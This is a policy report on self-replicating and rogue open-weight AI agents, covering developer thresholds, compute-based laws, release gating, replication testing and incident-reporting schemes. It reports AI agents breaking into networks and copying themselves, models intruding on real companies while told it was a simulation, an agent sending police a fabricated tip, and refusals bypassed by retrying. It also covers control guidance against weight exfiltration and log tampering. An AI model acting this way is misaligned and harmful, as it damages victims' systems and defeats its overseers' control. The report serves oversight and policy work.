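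The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues that AIs able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could amount to a new "superweapon", comparable with nuclear weapons and perhaps easier to acquire. The agents in the Taiwan operation also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, but the coverage reports no disruption at any of them. The center has in mind AIs that can defeat better-defended targets. Such an agent would no longer be weak, and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold would probably cover the model behind it if the model were OpenAI's.

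On present evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are right to consider runaway AI research a greater danger than weak rogue agents. But that is not a strong reason to neglect weak agents, because repairing television boxes and tracing botnets takes few people away from studying research automation. The first danger could also worsen the second. If AI speeds up research at companies that publish their model weights, small models will improve faster, and weak replicators will become capable sooner.

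The argument from computing power also applies only to agents on household devices. Cybernews quotes Zhou and Freeman on two other forms replication could take: a model that breaks into data centres at a high pace, and one that cheats people out of credit for computing services. Forty H100s fit into five ordinary servers with eight chips each, so an agent that could take and keep five such servers would have as much computing power as the whole fleet of two million televisions, in machines fast enough to use it well. Nobody has reported an agent that can do this, and the owners of such expensive servers have a strong reason to look for one.

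## Which developers and models the thresholds and laws cover

A company has to hold back a dangerous model only if it has promised to or a law requires it. Neither seems to apply to Qwen3.6-27B. Its developer, Alibaba, was not on METR's list of companies with a published safety policy at the end of 2025, and the model is probably too small for the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States. Many other strong open-weight models are in a similar position.

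### Where a developer's reach ends

A developer applies its thresholds to its own models, mostly by testing them before release. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to make models perform better. It promises to reassess its tests as needed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer respond to capabilities discovered later by adding filters, banning users or withdrawing the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

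OpenAI's framework covers the company's own open releases, such as gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and under it, testers should consider fine-tuning the model, as an attacker might. But testers can only try methods that exist when they test. The Toronto worm, for example, got much of its ability from a harness its creators built later. Nobody has to notify a model's developer before writing a better harness, and the developer could do little about it anyway.

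Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe the new version is significantly more capable. This is sensible inside a company that knows about every version of its models, but outsiders make the new versions of open-weight models, and nobody has a complete list of them.

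### When several parties contribute to one agent

Suppose somebody runs Qwen3.6-27B in OpenClaw on a rented server, and the agent breaks into another company's machine. Alibaba made the model but did not give it the task. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote software that works with many models, and they may not know who has installed it. The hosting company's customer may have given a false name, and the company probably can't tell what the agent is for. The operator chose the task and the permissions, but may be impossible to identify or may no longer control the agent.

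Reid and colleagues explain that the harness can include checkpoints at which a person has to approve an action. Whoever sets up the harness therefore decides how far the agent can act alone, whatever the model's developer intended. In the Taiwan attack, investigators identified the harnesses but not the model or the operator, so even a strict rule for model developers would have been hard to enforce.

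Commercial use can add more parties. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that model behaved dangerously, Moonshot could blame Anysphere's changes, and Anysphere could blame Moonshot's original training. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks, can also host a model whose weights are public.

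Reid and colleagues sort agents by how much governance they share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The less governance agents share, the less each agent's own organisation can do about failures. The researchers assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents involved, so their analysis is useful to a company that encounters a rogue agent but does not cover a population made up entirely of rogue agents.

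### Open-weight developers' own policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Google and Meta have published strong open-weight models. The list does not include the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, or the French company Mistral. Any of these six may have published a policy since then.

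Some of the companies without a policy had promised to publish one. Sixteen companies made that commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. At least eight of those twenty had therefore not published one by December 2025.

In METR's summary of the dangers each developer's policy addresses, only the entry for Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, mentions autonomous replication. A few other policies have broader categories that might include it, such as "loss of control" at xAI and Naver. Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

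If Alibaba adopted a policy like Google's, it could probably still publish a model like Qwen3.6-27B. Google DeepMind dropped its replication level in February 2025, and Google made Gemma4-26B-A4B, the model that Zhou and Freeman ran on television boxes. A model of that size is very unlikely to automate AI research.

Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it also lets the least careful developer affect what everyone else may release.

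A developer without a policy may still test its models, and so may outsiders. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Google, and self-replication is among the risks it assesses. But the laboratory did not develop these models, and it tested versions that were already public. Chinese developers must also follow Beijing's laws and content rules, as the Manhattan Institute notes, but rules about what a model may write would not prevent an agent from copying files.

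### How a rival's release can loosen OpenAI's rules

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release for a reason similar to Meta's. The danger would already exist, and OpenAI's own precautions could reduce it only to a limited extent.

OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but this condition requires very little when the rival's model is open-weight. AISI met few refusals when it tested open-weight models, and it got past those by trying again. Almost any monitoring by OpenAI would be more protective than that. The change must also not meaningfully increase overall risk, which is a stricter condition, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

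OpenAI requires no safeguards for replication, so the clause can't weaken any. It also doesn't require OpenAI to do anything extra, such as warning others, if a rival publishes a model that replicates well.

### How much warning a frontier test gives

Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic could still help with other companies' models, because testing a leading closed model can show others what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The amount of warning depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

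Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates, and AISI has measured the lag in hacking ability.

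| What was compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| General ability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on consumer GPUs, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | up to a year |

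AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. It also warns that its results cover only hacking abilities.

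*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's figure of four months into nearly eight. But this finding relies on private benchmarks, which may overstate the lag because the people who run them often use outside hosts that may serve a worse version of the model.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind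 the leading American models at writing exploits. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November, but AISI says its results can't predict whether they would.

#### From lag to warning time

The warning is shorter than the lag if a developer publishes its results late. If an open-weight model catches up after four months and the closed model's developer takes one month to publish, everyone else gets three months of warning. A finding held until Anthropic's next Risk Report could come too late to be useful. A developer can lengthen the warning by publishing results before release.

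Someone also has to test the closed model for the ability in question, and OpenAI's framework does not require such tests for replication. Without them, open-weight models could reach a dangerous level of replication ability with no warning, however long the lag was.

Large open-weight models are a limited threat on hijacked hardware, since few machines have the terabyte of memory that GLM-5.2 needs. The time until a small model catches up therefore matters more for a spreading agent. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, made a working copy in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. If Epoch AI's finding about consumer GPUs also held for replication, a small model would do as well by about February 2027. Nobody has shown that it holds, but Qwen3.6-27B had reached 33% by May 2026. There is little warning left to gain about weak replication, though a test of a closed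 model could still give useful warning of strong replication.

A few months' warning will help defenders only if they can act on it, and even well-maintained software may be exposed for a while. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Whom the four laws bind

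Four laws set duties for developers of the most powerful models, and all of them use size to decide who is covered.

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties.

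California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, uses similar thresholds, and Illinois's SB 315 also appears to be aimed at large developers of frontier models.

Alibaba's annual revenue is far above the $500 million threshold in the American laws, but the laws probably don't cover Qwen3.6-27B because Alibaba used too little computing power to train it.

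#### Estimating the training compute of Qwen3.6-27B

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters. The number of tokens has to be an assumption, and 36 trillion is a reasonable one, since *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives that number for Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model. The estimate is then

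6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

This is 58% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. For an earlier model, Qwen3-235B, the same method matches Epoch AI's estimate exactly. That model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Alibaba would have needed about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and more than 600 trillion to reach California's. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. A very long reinforcement learning stage could bring the total closer to the EU's threshold, but it would still be far below California's.

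#### What a compute threshold misses

Epoch AI's estimates show how weakly training compute now tracks ability. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
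| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4, although Moonshot used only about a quarter as much computing to train it. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, but Kimi K2.5 is below it. All four open-weight models in the table fall below it, though larger and newer ones may not. Even GPT-5 would be below California's threshold if the estimate for it is right.

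A developer can also make a small model stronger through distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Most of the compute then went into training the larger model, and may not count towards the smaller one's total. Improvements after release are even harder to count, because a better harness requires no training. A compute threshold also doesn't account for how many copies of a model are running, although that number largely determines what a spreading agent can do.

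Compute is still a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without relying on a well-designed and well-run test. The laws mainly target models that might cause catastrophes, and a compute threshold works fairly well for the largest closed models. Lowering the EU's threshold enough to include Qwen3.6-27B would also cover many more models, most of which will never harm anyone.

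#### Other routes to coverage

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it, so the Commission could in principle take replication into account. This is the most promising existing way to cover a model like Qwen3.6-27B. But if the developer had already published the weights, designation would come too late to recall them.

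In the EU, someone who modifies an open-weight model can also take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For Qwen3.6-27B, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that.

A California state department has to review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, so the 10²⁶ threshold may change. Ordinary criminal law covers break-ins whatever model an attacker uses. It can punish a person who releases a spreading agent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test a model before publishing it.

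### Whether to gate open releases

Several proposals in the United States would give the government more say over models before release. The most detailed is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. It would check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Replication is not on that list, though a model that is good at replicating would probably raise concerns about hacking.

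*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would go further in one respect, by creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including those in California, New York and Illinois. It is too early to say which bill might pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier safety rules, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government.

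For now, the federal approach is voluntary. A 2 June executive order asks agencies to set up a framework under which developers can show the government their models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not currently cover open models.

The argument for a gate is that a mistake can't be undone. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.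 This supports acting before publication.

#### The case for openness

Open-weight models are cheap, and many businesses already depend on them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to them because lower costs benefit companies across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Uren describes a congressional report on why American companies use Chinese models. In August, 60% of the American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter may not be typical, because its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, though they also exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

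Open-weight models have benefits besides lower cost. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Most of what outsiders know about replication comes from experiments on open-weight models, which researchers could run without a developer's permission.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos calls this claim overstated. Delangue's argument is strongest for companies like his own, whose staff know how to put such a model to use within hours, and much weaker for people with a hijacked television box, who have no security team and may not know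 anything is wrong.

The strongest practical objection to an American gate is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A US law could stop American companies from publishing or hosting a model, but would have much less influence over a Chinese company that published the weights in China. If the gate held back only American models, developers might switch to Chinese ones, and the number of capable open-weight models worldwide would hardly fall.

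Some proposals therefore try to increase the supply of American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Another bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. These bills might change which models Americans use, but a rogue agent could still download a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen.

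American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours competition, suggests granting it if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that few models may be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish. The evaluations would be required only of laboratories that wanted the exemption, and they would help with rogue agents only if they tested for self-replication.

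#### What a replication gate would hold back

The case for gating also depends on the level of replication. A weak replicator needs mostly ordinary skills that developers deliberately train coding agents to have, such as moving large files, installing software and fixing errors on an unfamiliar machine. Gating is hard to justify for weak replication, because a gate strict enough to stop Qwen3.6-27B would probably also stop most useful coding models of its size, and the copies already in circulation would remain available.

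A rule against publishing models that fail a test for strong replication is easier to justify. Few models, if any, would fail today, so the rule would restrict little, and publishing one that did fail could do irreversible harm. For weaker models, a duty to test before publication and share the results would make more sense than a ban. It would be far less of a burden than losing the models, and it would give hosting companies and security teams some time to prepare. The duty would have to cover the Chinese developers to be of much use.

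## Who measures the risk and records incidents

If open-weight models had to be tested before publication, someone would have to run the tests and someone would have to collect the results. Several capable organisations already test such models, but none seems to have a duty to check each new release for self-replication. Incident recording is weaker still, because most reporting schemes rely on the company that runs an agent to report what the agent did, and no company runs a rogue agent.

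### Who tests open-weight models

To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Testing an open-weight model requires neither, but the evaluator still needs money, staff and a reason to study replication instead of something else.

| Body | Who it answers to | Work on open-weight models | Replication tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Measures how far they trail closed models in hacking | RepliBench, 2025 |
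| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Has tested leading Chinese models | None known |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can evaluate models on the EU market | None known |
| METR | Its own board, as a nonprofit | Has measured how long a task some of them can complete | No regular series known |
| Palisade | Its own board, as a nonprofit | Tested four Qwen models | Break-in and copying, May 2026 |
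| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese research institution | Tests models from several developers | In its 2025 and 2026 risk reports |
| Concordia AI | Independent organisation in Beijing | Compares the risks of open and closed models | No regular series known |
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Anthropic | Tested models from Google, Alibaba and Z.ai | Three partial experiments, October 2026 |

AISI has more relevant experience than the other government bodies, but it chooses its own subjects. Its main published comparison of open and closed models covers hacking. It also studies what closed models do when nobody asks them to misbehave. In early August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel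 Sharing*.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Part of its mandate comes from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, under which NIST and CAISI should work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the centre's further aim that agents should "function securely on behalf of" their users, which is useful but assumes that an agent has a user.

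The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with legal power to make a developer cooperate. The AI Act also comes closest to naming the danger, because its preamble lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks. However, the office can evaluate models but doesn't have to test every release, and the Act's strictest duties probably don't apply to a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel can send the office a formal alert if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A bad result in an outside replication test could therefore lead to official action, but only if a panel member acted on it.

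The private groups have done most of the recent work on replication. They choose their projects based on their interests and funding, and nobody can hold them to a schedule. METR's study of Anthropic this autumn, for example, was about the speed of AI research, which the companies also prioritize in their own thresholds. Neither Palisade nor Anthropic's red team has promised to test the next Qwen or GLM model.

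The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to repeated testing, since both editions of its risk report cover self-replication. But an annual or occasional report will miss many releases, and the laboratory tests models that people can already download. A warning after a model's release can still help defenders if it comes before somebody builds a spreading agent.

A newer project could test models more regularly. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other companies. It is a set of free tools for assessing and reducing the security risks of AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the project's list of risks into a public safety index of open-weight and closed models. The index loses its value if it omits new models,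 so Artificial Analysis has a commercial reason to keep testing. The announced subjects don't include replication. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and is buying Hugging Face, so it would be better if someone else decided what counts as a bad result.

### What a regular replication test would cost

Money does not explain the lack of a regular test for small models. In the Palisade experiments a copy took at most an hour. Suppose an evaluator makes 60 attempts of an hour each and rents two A100s, one for the agent and one for its copy. At Sarı's median price of $1.94 an hour, the computing costs

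60 × 2 × $1.94 ≈ $233

If all 60 attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 5%. With only ten attempts, the number used in the Fudan tests, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level even if every attempt failed. Staff time would cost far more than the computing, and the largest open-weight models need many more GPUs, but a government institute could afford the staff and the GPUs.

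Work on other kinds of agent failure suggests that regular testing is practical. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 real incidents as offline tests, and estimate that running them all on a new model costs between 54 cents and $47. They have published their code so that developers can run the tests before each release. The tests cover accidents such as deleted databases, but a replication test could work the same way, with fixed targets and a program that checks whether the copy works.

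A serious weakness of a fixed test is that a better harness can bring out abilities the test missed, as the Toronto worm showed. An evaluator could therefore use two harnesses, a simple one that stays the same for years and the best one available at the time. The first would show whether models are improving, and the second would give a better idea of what someone could do with them now. The second test would also have to include older models, because people can still download them when a better harness comes out.

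### SAFE, a proposed exchange for incident reports

Incident records can supplement tests of what an agent could do by showing what agents have done. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes two ways of collecting these records. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continually exchange what they learn. In incident reporting, somebody formally notifies a designated authority of a particular event.

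The main new proposal is closer to the first. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, invited comments on a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft, modelling SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which people in aviation can confidentially report accidents they narrowly avoided. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and publish advice, and no single company would control its findings.

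Members would have to report certain events. 최 (Choi), writing for the Korean news agency Newspim, lists an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, one that leaks confidential information, and one that keeps exploring a live system after signs that it has no authority to be there. Near misses count too. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines:

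- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Describe the repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour deadline for notifying customers. A member would have to report an incident even if the agent mistook real systems for a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". This rule is sensible, given that Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests that the models had been told were simulated.

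The deadlines are better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping an agent. The whole attack on Taiwan's government lasted about as long as the four-business-day deadline, and Palisade's agent copied itself to three more machines in under three hours. The notice to affected organisations could come earlier, but SAFE would rely on a member spotting the incident.

Reports of near misses may be the most useful part of the scheme. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, it "never gets published". Records of failed replication attempts are essential because nobody can estimate the success rate from successes alone. Krell also points out that the usual way of reporting software flaws doesn't fit agents well. When a model misuses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty program to patch.

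#### Who has joined, and who hasn't

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July and which has more than 100 members. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation took over the alliance on 2 September to give it a neutral home. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Those four companies have disclosed most of this year's best-known incidents, so without them SAFE would miss much of what it was designed to collect.

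Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. He did not explain OpenAI's absence, and he conceded that companies would weigh sharing against their own interests. They also have a legal reason to hesitate. Newspim reports that the draft contains no safe harbour, a rule that would protect a company from legal consequences when it reports its own mistakes. The backers still expect firms to take part, because security companies have long exchanged information about threats.

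SAFE still seems to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments, and nobody appears to have announced since that SAFE is accepting reports.

### Ledgers and registers of past incidents

For now, outsiders compile incident records from what companies choose to publish. The security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. By 30 October, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

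If a rogue agent's population doubled every five days, it would grow about 16,000-fold in the 70 days before disclosure. The true median delay may be longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies have not yet disclosed, so it misses slow disclosures from recent months. An incident that began on 1 September, for example, could be in the October count only if the company disclosed it within 59 days.

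Recent cases involved delays of similar length. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare statistics portal. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went unnoticed for 72 days. Companies often keep their logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time a victim hears of an incident.

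About seven of the 59 disclosures (12%) named the exact model. The ledger therefore can't show how incidents divide between open-weight and closed models, let alone whether the open-weight share is rising.

Manifold's definition also leaves out much of what counts as rogue in the narrow sense. The attack on Taiwan would not qualify, since whoever ran those agents presumably wanted the data. An agent released to spread would not qualify either, because it would be doing what its creator intended. It is hard to say what an abandoned agent's operator intended after they stopped paying attention.

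Three other registers don't depend on an operator to report, so they could in principle record a rogue agent. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. The Loss of Control Observatory, from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for cases in what users post online. However, these registers can only record what somebody has made public, and journalists and users may never notice an agent on a neglected server.

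Public reports are also unreliable in the details. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed source available, they confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, or 30%. Sources contradicted another two, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the contradicted reports involved a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model, which are details that an accurate count of incidents with open-weight models would need.

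The totals differ too much between collections for any of them to measure how common the problem is. Manifold lists 59 incidents, while the Mitiga executive counts about 30 that the four large developers have disclosed since July and thinks the real number is over 80. Wang and colleagues' collection is much larger, partly because it includes demonstrations on commercial products and developers' own evaluations.

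### What the law requires companies to report

A record of incidents depends on what companies are willing to disclose, but a few laws make reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that causes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice sets shorter deadlines for developers who sign it, including five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. This rule is relevant to replication, but it has little meaning for a model whose weights are already public.

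California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The California law also lets members of the public submit reports, which is unusual and would be valuable if a rogue agent had no operator. But the law defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, which almost certainly don't include Qwen3.6-27B. A Californian who found a copy of that model on a server could report it, but the discovery would not count as a critical safety incident.

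Australia is planning a duty aimed more directly at agents. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) relays an ABC News report that AI companies would have to notify both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The government hoped to introduce the law before the end of 2026. OpenAI has since apologised for notifying the government late about the Medicare breach. The new duty should shorten such delays, but it too would fall on AI companies, and Alibaba might not know that someone was using its model in Australia.

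Ordinary cybersecurity law instead puts the reporting duty on the victim. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, whether a rogue agent or a human criminal caused it. Households and most small firms have no such duty, and a victim who reports a stolen password or a slow server may not realise that an AI agent was responsible.

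### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as the US government's first effort to advise developers on such incidents.

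The agencies introduce the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. It occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around limits its operator has set, either on the task or to keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, an SI control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

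The advice covers everything from preparation to public reporting. Before a test, the operator should give agents as little access as possible, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. During the test, the operator should monitor the agent's reasoning and actions and make sure the agent can't alter the logs. If something goes wrong, the operator should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, then restart only after checking that the repaired controls would have caught the incident.

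These are good precautions against the kind of escape that hit Hugging Face in July, and the warning about copying weights shows that the agencies are considering replication. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, says the guidance is mainly for advanced agents that companies have not yet deployed and other "high-risk, non-public systems", categories that exclude a published Qwen model that someone runs on a rented server.

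#### The objection that it overlooks victims

The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the guidance is written for a handful of laboratories, although about half of the incidents he counts reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. He also says the definition leaves out actions an attacker causes by planting instructions in what the agent reads, and the list of things to monitor leaves out accounts and access tokens, through which an agent working in a company usually acts.

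He is right about the intended reader, but the guidance does more for victims than his criticism suggests. According to National Law Review, under the guidance developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach its final target, and give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts. Victims could use these to work out what the agent touched, which their own logs might not show. The omission of planted instructions is also less serious than it sounds, because such attacks are ordinary cybersecurity incidents for which older guidance exists.

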